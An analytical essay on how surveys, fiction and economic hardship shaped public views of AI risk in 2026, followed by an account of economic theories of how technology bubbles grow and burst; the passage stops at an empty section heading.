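Longer arguments may persuade people in ways that a headline or a slogan can't. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave a 13-minute talk on the book to about 180 people at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience did the same afterward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

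The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each, so the median couldn't rise by less than 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

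The newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The experts may have already heard the arguments, or they may have found Kestin's objections more convincing than the newcomers did, but ten people are too few to tell.

The audience was unusual even before Soares spoke. When researchers asked AI scientists a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5%. People who spend an evening on a book with that title probably already take the danger seriously, and about half the audience didn't complete both surveys. Some may have felt they ought to agree with Soares, who was also one of the two people studying the results. The talk probably changed some minds, but the survey can't show whether those changes lasted into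 the following week.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied a different suspicion, that journalists feed hype by describing AI as if it were human. They analysed answers from 815 Americans recruited through Prolific. Most of them read seven or eight pages about either language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of the packets used human-like descriptions. One version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them".

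The human-like wording made little or no difference to what people thought about AI's effects on society, its safety or its ability to replace doctors. Changing "think" to "process" in one article therefore probably won't reduce hype much. Small effects could still build up over years of reading, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge.

Another 97 participants read extracts about the dangers of AI, including one that compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated that the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't, a ratio called the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor for safety testing was 37.

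The second figure is less reliable than it seems. The questions about safety testing differed before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order, so the later questions may have been more likely to produce sceptical answers. Surprisingly, the evidence on whether people became more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive. A text about catastrophe can apparently make people think worse of AI in general without clearly convincing them of the catastrophe.

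### The memo from 2028

One of the most widely read AI stories of 2026 was a fictional memo set in June 2028, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which the investment research firm Citrini Research posted online on Sunday 22 February. In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. It is described at the start as "a scenario, not a prediction".

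In the story, AI works very well. Companies replace office workers with it and spend part of the savings on more AI. The workers then have less to spend, so other companies sell less and protect their profits by replacing workers too. AI agents also shop for bargains for consumers. This hurts the delivery company DoorDash, because agents check twenty rival apps for the lowest fee, which a human customer wouldn't do. It also hurts Mastercard, because agents avoid card charges.

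Citrini's scenario is a story about job loss rather than a doom narrative, because nobody dies and the machines don't take over, but Fortune (2026) placed it among the month's "viral doomsday essays". Another of those essays, by the AI executive Matt Shumer, had 85 million views on X, though a view there may only mean that the post appeared on someone's screen. The scenario also shows that "optimistic" can mean little on its own, because Citrini started from very hopeful assumptions about what AI would be able to do and imagined how they could lead to an economic crisis.

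On Monday the Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points and only 27% of stocks rose, according to the market commentator James DePorre (2026), who called the memo the primary reason. The financial newsletter writer Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that DoorDash fell 6.6%. Oninvest reports that every company named in the memo lost several percent.

The timing and the list of companies whose shares fell make it plausible that the memo caused some of the losses. But it came out on a Sunday, so Monday's prices also reflected other news since Friday. In *This Citrini Research Article Is Driving the Market Sell Off*, Kelvin Learns Investing (2026) blames the memo for the fall in technology shares but acknowledges that many people were blaming tariff threats. The list of companies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Citrini picked ones that seemed vulnerable to AI,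 and other investors could have picked the same ones without reading the memo. TheStreet Pro says its writers had been discussing these fears for some time.

Economists try to separate such causes with an event study. They estimate how much a share would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and subtract that from its actual move. If a share that usually moves in line with the market falls 6% on a day when the market falls 2%, the remaining 4 percentage points need another explanation. This removes the effect of a tariff scare only if it hits all companies equally.

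*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes an event study of the three days centred on 24 February, a window that includes the Monday. Trading rose to about twice its normal level both in companies that sell AI-related services and in the comparison companies, which suggests that something had affected the whole market. On average, the sellers' share prices stayed close to what one would expect, while those of financial companies that use AI fell further, which fits the memo's story about payment firms a little. However, the study used a list of only about thirty companies and wasn't designed to test the memo, so it can't separate the memo's effect from that of other news in those three days. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) is about right to suggest that the fall may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

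A better test would compare the named companies with similar ones that Citrini left out, and would look for moves on other days when the same fears were in the news.

A story with no new facts can move prices because an investor who thinks the memo is nonsense still has a reason to sell if she expects millions of other readers to take it seriously. One sceptic, the large trading firm Citadel Securities, responded that the real crisis was ignorance of basic economics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

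Whatever effect the memo had in February, AI shares carried the Nasdaq-100 to a record in early October, the month in which Citrini had imagined the market would peak. A steep fall followed. The matching date was probably luck, because accounts of the fall don't attribute it to the mass unemployment that drives Citrini's story.

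## How war and economic uncertainty shape expectations

In its memo, Citrini imagined AI causing an economic crisis, but much of the strain that Americans felt in 2026 came from the war in Iran, which helped push oil as high as $118 a barrel by late October. Martin writes in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* that voters in the midterm elections were fed up with the effect of expensive energy on the cost of living.

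Three theories predict different effects of war and economic uncertainty on what people expect from AI. If people can only worry about so much, war and fuel prices should leave them less worried about AI. If people who feel powerless take comfort in the idea of progress, hard times should make hopeful stories about AI more appealing. And if people blame AI for their troubles, hard times should turn them against it.

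### Whether people run out of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber coined the phrase "finite pool of worry" in 2006, according to *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*. Her hypothesis is that worry about one threat reduces worry about others. Hoes and Gilardi found no sign of this in the minutes after people read headlines about AI, but their result may not apply to something as prolonged as a war.

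Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, tested her hypothesis using the arrival of COVID-19 in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023). They measured people's worry about a threat separately from their attention to it, such as how often they thought or talked about it. The data, described in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), included about 15,000 survey responses from two cities each in China, Italy and the United States, starting in December 2019, as well as 5,000 responses from a representative American survey, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

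As cases of the virus rose, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but didn't worry about them less. People who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about climate change too.

Both changes in the surveys were tiny. In the tables for an early version of the study, a hundredfold rise in daily cases was associated with a rise of about 0.05 points in worry about climate change on the survey's scale, and an equally small fall in how much people thought about it. Worry about the economy rose by almost 0.3 points. The surveys are therefore good evidence against a large fall in worry about climate change, but weak evidence that one worry increases another.

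Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, followed the same 1,858 people in Britain from April 2019 to June 2020 and also found little decline in concern about climate change. Even in June 2020, the group considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

Studies of Twitter seem to support Weber's hypothesis better. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that these tweets also expressed less fear and anxiety during surges, though the link weakened in 2021 and 2022. But the most anxious people may have been tweeting about the virus instead, which would be a change in attention.

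Economic trouble and war may work differently from a pandemic. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) cites studies from Britain and the United States in which concern about climate change seemed to fall during a recession. It also cites an experiment in which reminding Europeans of the pandemic or of Russian aggression reduced their support for climate policies. These Europeans were not living through the war, so they were more like Americans reading about Iran than like people under attack.

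Błaszczyk and Dyczek studied people living through a war, using a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults from autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about suffering bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years, compared with 44% of those least affected. This is the opposite of what the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis predicts, which is that people who worry more about one problem worry less about others. But the survey took place only once, so it can't show that the war raised anyone's worry. Anxious people may be more likely to report both that the war changed their lives and that they worry about the weather. Some people may also have been thinking of environmental damage from the war itself, such as the destruction of the Kakhovka dam.

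Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on worry about AI. If worry about AI behaves like worry about climate change, a war should make people talk about AI less without making them much less afraid of it.

### Where AI ranks among other problems

People can also decide to deal with the most urgent problem first, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls rational prioritization. Someone doing this may put AI below war on a list of problems while being just as worried about AI as before. The list measures salience, which is how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other problems.

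Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The survey came from the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group where two of the researchers work.

A year later, the polling company Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the five countries Seismic had surveyed. Just over a third put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between countries, according to GZERO Media (2026).

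AI may have risen up the list despite a year of war and inflation, but the surveys asked different questions, so they can't confirm it. Public First asked about the next five years, and a person can think that war is the biggest problem now and that AI will be the biggest one by 2031. AI can also be one of someone's top concerns without outranking war. Comparing answers from the same five countries would remove one difference between the surveys, but only repeating the same question would remove the others.

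Surveys that list problems can also record worry about AI under other answers. In Ipsos' *What Worries the World?* (2026), the leading worries across 30 countries in June were crime, inflation, unemployment, poverty and corruption. A translator losing customers to a chatbot, for example, might well answer "unemployment".

### Hope when life feels out of control

When people can't control their own lives, they can get comfort from believing that somebody or something else is in control. Psychologists call this compensatory control, and religion is the usual example. Bastiaan Rutjens, Frenk van Harreveld and Joop van der Pligt proposed in *Yes we can* (2010) that belief in progress can provide the same comfort, because it implies that humanity will eventually get its problems under control.

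*Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) describes four studies in full. In the first, students recalled a recent event that they either could or couldn't control, such as a missed train connection. They then read an essay arguing that human progress is an illusion. Students who had recalled an event they couldn't control rated the essay's author lower.

In the second study, students gave three reasons why the future was controllable or uncontrollable. Some then rated the same essay about progress, and the rest rated an equally critical one about the Dutch railways. Thinking about an uncontrollable future lowered ratings only for the essay about progress, so the effect wasn't just a general hostility to critics.

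The third study compared 25 students on a flight with 18 on a university campus. The passengers felt less in control and believed more strongly in progress. In the last study, students who had thought about lacking control gave higher priority to funding stem cell research and nanotechnology than other students did. Some also drew lines showing how they expected technology to develop up to 2100, and theirs rose more steeply.

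| Study | People | Measure | Less control | More control | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled event | 36 | Rating of the essay's author, 1 to 9 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Imagined future | About half of 155 | Rating of the essay's author, 1 to 9 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Flight and campus | 43 | Belief in progress, 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Drawn lines | 43 | Rise in technology by 2100, in millimetres | 17.8 | 14.1 | 0.7 |

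The last column shows the gap between the groups divided by the typical spread of answers within them. A difference of 0.7 would put the average passenger above about three-quarters of the students on campus, a large difference for something as minor as sitting on a plane.

The estimated difference of 0.7 may be too large. With only 43 people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3. Even if it were 0.7, a study of that size would miss it about four times in ten, so an unbroken run of successes is a bit lucky. The passengers also weren't a random group, and students who are travelling may be more optimistic about the future than students who stay on campus.

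Later papers by the same group support the idea, but independent replications would be stronger evidence. The better-known version of the idea concerns religion. In 2018, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues repeated an experiment on loss of control and belief in a controlling God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, and found no effect. Belief in progress could still respond differently, particularly among people who aren't religious, but the result makes the four small studies harder to rely on.

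Even if the effect is real, it may not apply to AI. A stem cell laboratory doesn't threaten a student's sense of control, but people in Seismic's research described AI as something that happens to them. A clerk who feels powerless because her employer is replacing staff with software is unlikely to find much comfort in better software, though she might still take comfort in medical progress.

Hopeful stories about technology can also change what people do. In *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014), people who saw science portrayed as advancing rapidly then behaved in less environmentally friendly ways. If this carries over to AI, someone who expects it to solve climate change may see less reason to cut back on driving.

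### Hard times and blame

Poorer people in Seismic's survey were substantially more concerned about AI's negative effects, while optimism was concentrated among men and the better-off. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that wealthier people trust institutions because the system works for them, and see AI as part of that system. In their view, people with less money think the system is failing them and object to AI as part of it.

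That explanation is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it. Poorer workers may correctly think they have more to lose, or they may have jobs in which a chatbot isn't much help. To learn whether hardship changes opinions, researchers would have to ask the same people about AI before and after they lost a job or their rent went up.

People can also fear for their jobs in a good economy. Many Americans were worried about AI and employment in 2025, when unemployment was only 4.2%. In focus groups, people often talked about respect and about being replaceable, which suggests that they were worried about job quality as well as unemployment.

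People who lose out to technology often blame something else. Using a survey from the 2016 American election, the political scientist Nicole Wu found that workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free trade and immigration. A foreign factory is easier to be angry at than a gradual improvement in software. AI may be an easier target because it has famous owners and very large data centers.

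The best historical comparison is the Great Depression. At its worst, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and many people blamed machines. In the winter of 1932–33, a group of engineers called the Technocrats became briefly famous for arguing that machines produced so much, with so little labour, that the existing economy could no longer work. They wanted to keep the machines and have engineers run the economy so that everyone could share the output. The same hardship, and the same diagnosis, could lead people to blame technology or to put their hopes in it.

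In a 1930 essay, the economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" for jobs disappearing faster than people can find new uses for labour. He called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that within a century people in advanced economies would be four to eight times richer and might work 15 hours a week. He had been giving versions of the essay as a talk since 1928, so his optimism did not begin as a response to the 1929 crash. The fear of technological unemployment also predated the Depression. In 1927, an English bishop suggested that scientists take a ten-year holiday.

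The Depression probably made more people listen to existing ideas about machines causing unemployment. That diagnosis was mostly wrong. By 1944, with the government buying enormous quantities of weapons, American unemployment was just over 1%, although factories had more machinery than ever. The main problem had been that people and companies weren't spending. This shows that people in a slump can easily mistake a lack of spending for the effect of a new machine. Fears about AI and jobs could still be right, because AI might replace a much wider range of work.

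### When slowing down looks like the danger

Fear of a rival gives governments another reason to tell a hopeful story about AI. If AI determines which country is strongest, someone who wants to slow it down for safety appears to be helping the enemy. The danger is then seen as the other side getting the technology first, rather than the technology getting out of control.

The argument can be sound. It makes sense for a government to slow down if

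fall in the risk of an accident × harm from an accident > rise in the risk of losing the race × harm from losing

Suppose slowing down would cut a country's risk of a terrible accident from 5% to 3% but raise its risk of losing from 20% to 30%. Slowing down is worth it only if the accident would be more than five times as bad as losing. If the country has a large lead, and slowing down raises its risk of losing only from 5% to 6%, the accident need only be more than half as bad as losing. The decision therefore depends heavily on the size of the lead, which governments often badly misjudge.

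In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. The Soviets had just launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and their leader Nikita Khrushchev liked to boast about his missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies used satellite photographs to help estimate that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy a thousand of its new Minuteman missiles.

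Fear of a rival is sometimes justified. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. Rivals can still reach some agreements during a race. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Those tests were easy to detect from abroad, but AI training is harder to detect because a laboratory can do it in a building that looks like any other data centre.

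American officials in 2026 talked about China in much the same way. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that if the government required approval for AI models, as it does for medicines, "we could lose this AI race to China". *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), which quotes Sacks, also quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and reports his claim that whoever leads in AI will largely lead the world.

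These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the American lead is as large as Trump said, the country could do some safety testing without losing the race. People elsewhere doubt that there is a lead at all. In Public First's survey, people in 11 of the 15 countries saw China as the dominant AI power. Many Americans agreed, though just over half chose their own country. The survey measured reputation, not which country has the better models.

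In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. Republicans cared more about competing than Democrats did. A voter can want both safety and a lead over China, but the argument that the US must win the race persuades her to accept less safety only if she cares a lot about winning and thinks safety would make it harder.

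### What happened in 2026

The finite pool of worry hypothesis predicted 2026 poorly. AI was a top concern for over a third of people in Public First's survey, and Pew found Americans as worried about AI in June as in 2023. Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached an enormous audience in September, while oil was rising to $118. People might have been even more worried about AI without the war, but the polls can't show whether they would have been.

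Americans didn't turn to AI for hope either. Public First has asked them every year since 2024 whether AI will make society better or worse. The share who said "better" was 39% in 2024, 40% in 2025 and 31% in 2026, while the share who said "worse" rose from 34% to 36% and then 40%. In 2024, the share who expected AI to make life better for the next generation was 10 points larger than the share who expected it to make life worse. By 2026, it was 4 points smaller.

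Blame is a better explanation, because views of AI worsened as living costs rose, and the voters who punished the government over energy prices also voted against data centres on the same day. Electricity bills connect the two votes only loosely, since the war raised the price of oil and American power stations burn very little of it. Voters may have been treating petrol and electricity as part of the same cost-of-living problem.

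AI systems also got better at office work that year, and frightening stories about unemployment, such as Citrini's, spread widely. The steepest decline in Public First's survey was among Americans aged 18 to 24, who have particular reason to worry about entry-level jobs. Some people may also have turned against AI because they associate it with Trump, who was unpopular for other reasons. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI. The attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for slower progress came too late to affect Public First's results, but they may have influenced the autumn polls and the election.

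India and Singapore, which import most of their oil, also had to pay more for it, yet Dahlkamp reports that people in both countries still widely expected AI to benefit society. This suggests that expensive energy alone doesn't turn people against AI. Their governments may have protected them from the worst of the price increases, or people may blame AI only when they already distrust the companies that make it.

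Researchers could isolate the effect of hardship by comparing similar places that the oil shock hit differently. In a made-up example, the share of people who expect AI to harm society rises from 40% to 50% in a region where fuel costs soared, and from 40% to 47% in a region where they hardly changed. Other factors, such as news about AI, probably account for seven points of the first region's rise, and fuel costs might account for the other three. A national average would show only that opinion of AI got worse in the year of the war.

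## How a technology bubble grows and bursts

A bubble can form around a technology that works, so the good news that starts one is often true. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger, drawing on the work of the economist Hyman Minsky, described what usually happens next in *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978). The original good news, which he called a "displacement", changes where people expect to make money. Early profits follow, and a story spreads that there is much more to come. Banks lend more freely, and people who have never bought shares start buying them. Eventually some investors doubt the story and sell. Prices fall, lenders ask for their money back, and borrowers have to sell at whatever price they can get.

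Phelan, Wieman and L'Huillier (2023), in *Technology Shocks and Predictable Minsky Cycles*, note that the Great Depression, Japan's slump in the 1990s and the Great Recession all followed periods of major innovation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly every decade since 1800 has had major innovation. Historians also write mostly about booms that ended badly, but many industries whose shares rise steeply keep rising, as Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) point out in *Bubbles for Fama*. American health care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year on average for another three years. The first few of Kindleberger's stages can therefore happen without the rest.

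### A story that spreads like an infection

The economist Robert Shiller argues in *Narrative Economics* (2019) that popular stories help cause booms and slumps, and that they spread much like diseases. He borrows a model from epidemiology that divides people into those who haven't caught the story yet, those who are spreading it and those who have lost interest.

Suppose that in one week, 1,000 enthusiasts for an invention win over 500 new people, while 250 of the 1,000 get bored. Their number grows by 25% a week at first. But as the story spreads, more of the people they talk to have already heard it. Once half the population has heard it, every 1,000 enthusiasts win over only 250 new people a week, just enough to replace those who get bored. After that, the number of enthusiasts falls, even though nobody has learned anything new about the invention. If the share price depends on new buyers,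 it will stop rising too.

Unlike flu, a story about easy profits becomes more infectious as more people catch it, because rising prices seem to confirm it. In *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Xiong (2013) credits Shiller's earlier work with describing this feedback, in which an invention raises prices and the higher prices make investors confident enough to pay even more. The disease model fits almost any story that becomes popular and then fades, so a good fit is weak evidence that stories cause booms. Rising prices may instead cause people to talk more about shares.

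Professionals can spread a story they don't fully believe. In a theory by Xiong and two colleagues, a financial adviser worries that his clients will take him for an old fogey who doesn't understand new technology, so he recommends technology shares more strongly than he thinks they deserve. Experienced clients allow for the exaggeration, but naive ones take him at his word.

### Borrowed money and new buyers

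Minsky classified borrowing by how the borrower expects to repay it. Suppose three companies each borrow $100 million at 8% interest to build machines. The first earns $15 million a year, which covers the $8 million of interest and gradually repays the loan. The second earns $8 million, so it can pay the interest but will need a new loan when the old one falls due. The third earns $4 million and has to borrow more to pay the rest of the interest, which it can do only while lenders believe its machines are gaining value. Minsky called these hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance.

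He argued that lenders relax after several good years, and that more borrowers end up like the third company. A long boom therefore makes the economy more fragile. It also hides that fragility, because few borrowers default while prices are rising, so lending looks safer than ever.

New buyers bring more money, but they may never have lived through a crash. In *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, Greenwood and Nagel compare younger and older fund managers during the dot-com boom. Around its peak, the younger managers held more technology shares relative to the benchmarks for their types of fund. They also tended to buy more technology shares after prices had risen, which the older managers didn't do.

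Laboratory experiments also suggest that trading experience matters. In 1988, Vernon Smith and two colleagues had people trade an asset that made payments for a fixed number of rounds and then expired. Everyone knew how likely each payment was, so they could work out what the asset was worth, but they often paid far more. According to Xiong, later experiments found that more experienced traders disagreed less about future prices and traded less.

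### Paying more than anyone thinks a share is worth

Investors who believe a hopeful story can buy shares, but those who want to bet against it have to sell shares short, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. This is often difficult, so doubters often can only stay out. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when short selling is difficult, prices mostly reflect the opinions of optimists.

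Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, turn Miller's argument into a formula. Investors' estimates of a share's future value range evenly from *μ* − *κ* to *μ* + *κ*, and *R* is the discount they need for bearing the risk. If they can sell short freely, the price is *μ* − *R*. If they can't, and *κ* is larger than *R*, the price is

*μ* + *κ* − 2√(*κR*)

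Suppose investors' estimates of a share's value range from $55 to $145, so that *μ* is 100 and *κ* is 45, and suppose *R* is 5. The price is $95 with short selling and $115 without it, even though the average estimate is the same in both cases. The price is higher without short selling because everyone who thinks the share is worth less than $115 has left the market.

The buyers in Miller's argument think the share is worth what they pay. *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) instead describes buyers who pay more than their own valuation because they expect to resell. Its theory builds on earlier work by Michael Harrison and David Kreps.

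In a simple example, there are two groups of investors. Next year, one group will value a share at $120 and the other at $80, and each group is equally likely to be the hopeful one. An investor who had to keep the share would expect it to be worth $100 to her, the average of the two. But if she can sell it, she can count on $120 either way, because she will either value the share at $120 herself or be able to sell it to the other group for that much. She is therefore willing to pay $120 today, even though everybody expects only $100 from holding the share.

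The example depends on several assumptions. Nobody can sell short. If short selling were possible, next year's pessimists could sell borrowed shares and push the price below $120. Buyers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result, and they don't discount money they will receive later. (If they wanted a return of 5%, they would pay about $114.) The optimists have enough money to buy all the shares, and there are enough of them to bid the price up to $120.

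Xiong gives a less extreme example. A share pays $100 after two good years, $50 after one good year and one bad one, and nothing after two bad years. Two investors agree that the first year has a 50% chance of being good. One keeps that estimate for the second year whatever happens in the first. The other raises it to 80% after a good first year and lowers it to 20% after a bad one.

| | First investor's valuation | Second investor's valuation | Market price |
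|---|---|---|---|
| After a good first year | $75 | $90 | $90 |
| After a bad first year | $25 | $10 | $25 |
| Today | $50 | $50 | $57.50 |

Today's price is $57.50, the average of $90 and $25. The investors agree about what the share is worth today, and the extra $7.50 comes only from knowing that they will disagree later.

In the 2003 theory, investors disagree because each group trusts a different source of information too much. New technology makes this worse because it has no long record to check opinions against. Whenever another group becomes more optimistic than the current owners, it buys their shares and gains the chance to resell them. Many small disagreements can therefore add up to a large bubble, even if investors on average are not too optimistic.

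If the theory is right, high prices should come with heavy trading, and they often do. Xiong reports that at the peak of the dot-com boom, internet companies made up about 6% of the American stock market's value but 20% of its trading. He also describes a bubble in China from 2005 to 2008, when short selling was illegal there. Traders bought contracts giving them the right to sell certain shares at a fixed price. The shares had risen so far above that price that most of the contracts were almost certain to expire worthless, which anyone could check. Yet the average contract changed hands more than three times a day. Some buyers may not have understood what they were buying, but the rest must have hoped to resell the contracts.

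### Why informed sceptics may not stop it

Many economists, including Eugene Fama, have argued that well-informed investors will sell an overpriced share until its price is right again, but doing this can be expensive. Suppose a fund is sure that a share is worth $20 and sells it short at $100. If the price first rises to $200, the fund is down $100 a share, and its clients may take their money out. If they do, the fund has to buy the shares back, which pushes the price up further. It then loses at least $100 a share, even if the price later falls to $20.

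In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) show that a bubble can survive even when the sceptics together have enough money to burst it. In their model, a share's price first rises quickly for good reasons, then at some unknown moment begins to exceed the share's real value. Informed investors notice this one after another, and none of them knows how many others noticed earlier. The price falls only when enough of them have sold, so an investor who sells alone misses any further gains.

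Suppose the bubble earns her 3% a month more than a safe investment would, and she would lose 30% if it burst. Let *p* be the chance that it bursts this month. Staying in pays on average if

(1 − *p*) × 3 > *p* × 30

which is true as long as *p* is below about 9%. If she thinks that most others haven't noticed the bubble yet, she will put *p* lower than that and keep her shares, even though she is certain that they are overpriced. She plans to sell just before everyone else does, which most investors can't manage.

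The bubble can continue even after every informed investor knows about it, because they don't know that the others know. They lack common knowledge, which John Schulman hoped the AI researchers' open letter would create. A public event can create it by giving everyone the same moment to sell, so news with little real information can cause a large fall. Citrini's fictional memo may have had a somewhat similar effect in February 2026.

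Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, tested whether sophisticated investors bet against the dot-com boom or invested in it. They studied 53 hedge fund managers, using the quarterly reports that large investors must file with the American securities regulator. They defined technology shares as those of the 20% of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, these shares made up 31% of the hedge funds' shareholdings but only 21% of the whole market.

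The reports leave out short positions, so the funds could also have been betting against technology. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked by looking at how closely the funds' returns followed the prices of technology shares. They found that short selling had not cancelled out the funds' bets on technology.

The funds tended to sell individual technology shares before those shares fell, and their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter. They had no such success with other kinds of shares. This suggests that they knew they were in a bubble driven by other investors' enthusiasm, though they may just have been good at judging technology companies. They held only about 0.3% of American shares, so they could hardly have caused the boom.

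*Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) covers more kinds of investor and also supports the theory. While prices were rising, institutions bought more of the new technology shares than individuals did. In March 2000 institutions sold heavily, while individuals bought faster than before.

Investors who knowingly join a bubble can still lose money. Abreu and Brunnermeier give the example of Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed a large fund for the investor George Soros. He knew that technology shares were overpriced but thought the boom would last longer, and he resigned in April 2000 as his losses mounted. The manager of another famous fund, Tiger, refused to buy technology shares. Tiger fell behind its rivals and closed before the crash.

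### Falling behind the neighbours

Fund managers who miss a boom risk losing clients, but ordinary savers can also have a reason to join one. In *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer show that sensible, cautious people may put too much money into a risky technology, sometimes so much that they should expect to lose money on average. In their theory, people need to keep up with their peers because they will later compete with them for the same things, not because they envy them.

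Suppose, for example, that every family in a town has $100,000 and wants to buy a home next year. Technology shares are equally likely to turn $100,000 into $180,000 or $10,000, so a family that buys them ends up with $95,000 on average. If nearly everyone buys the shares, house prices will rise or fall with them, to $180,000 or $10,000. A family that also bought the shares can afford a house either way, while one that kept its money in the bank can afford a house only if the shares do badly. The risky shares are therefore the safer choice for a family that needs one house and would have little use for a second.

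The family has this reason to buy the shares only because its neighbours are buying them. The same three economists argue in *Relative Wealth Concerns and Financial Bubbles* (2008) that investors can therefore herd into risky shares even though the bubble will probably burst. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) describes their idea as the fear of being the only one in the neighbourhood to miss the "next big thing".

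This theory describes what could happen, but it needs evidence that people invest this way. One test would be whether people who compete for houses with neighbours made rich by technology buy more technology shares than similar people elsewhere. Many people in those areas work in technology, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

Companies may follow their rivals for a similar reason. A chief executive who overspends on data centres alongside all her competitors can blame the industry, but she may lose her job if she spends too little and the technology succeeds.

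### Doubt and forced selling

Investors often begin to doubt a company when the enormous profits it promised don't arrive. It can explain one bad quarter, but after several it may run out of cash and have to ask them for more.

High prices also encourage companies to sell more shares. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2005) connects the size of a bubble to the number of shares that people can trade. A few optimists may be able to buy all the available shares at a very high price. When a company first lists its shares, its founders and early backers usually have to wait several months before selling theirs, a period known as a lock-up. When the lock-up ends and many more shares come onto the market, sellers also need less optimistic buyers, who will pay less.

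A fall in price can reveal doubts that the boom had hidden. Pessimists who can't sell short stay out of the market, so nobody knows how pessimistic they are. Xiong describes a theory by Harrison Hong and Jeremy Stein in which some optimists leave and the price drops. Everyone then watches whether the pessimists will buy at the lower price. If they don't, the remaining investors conclude that the bad news is worse than they thought and sell too.

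Debt makes the fall steeper. Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares with $50 of her own money and a $50 loan, and the lender requires her own stake to be at least 40% of the shares' value. If the price falls by 20%, her shares are worth $80 and her stake is $30, or 37.5%. To get back to 40%, she has to sell $5 of shares and use the money to repay part of the loan. If the price falls by another 20%, her remaining $75 of shares is worth $60 and her stake is $15. She then has to sell $22.50 of shares, more than a third of what she has left. When thousands of borrowers do this on the same day, their sales push the price down further and force others to sell.

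Economists call the start of a bubble's collapse a Minsky moment. Markus Brunnermeier notes in his lecture slides that trivial news can set one off. He adds that bubbles built on credit do extra damage because they can weaken banks, which then can't lend to healthy businesses. Savers who bought the same shares with their own money would lose just as much, but their losses would be less likely to spread.

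### The case that investors made no mistake

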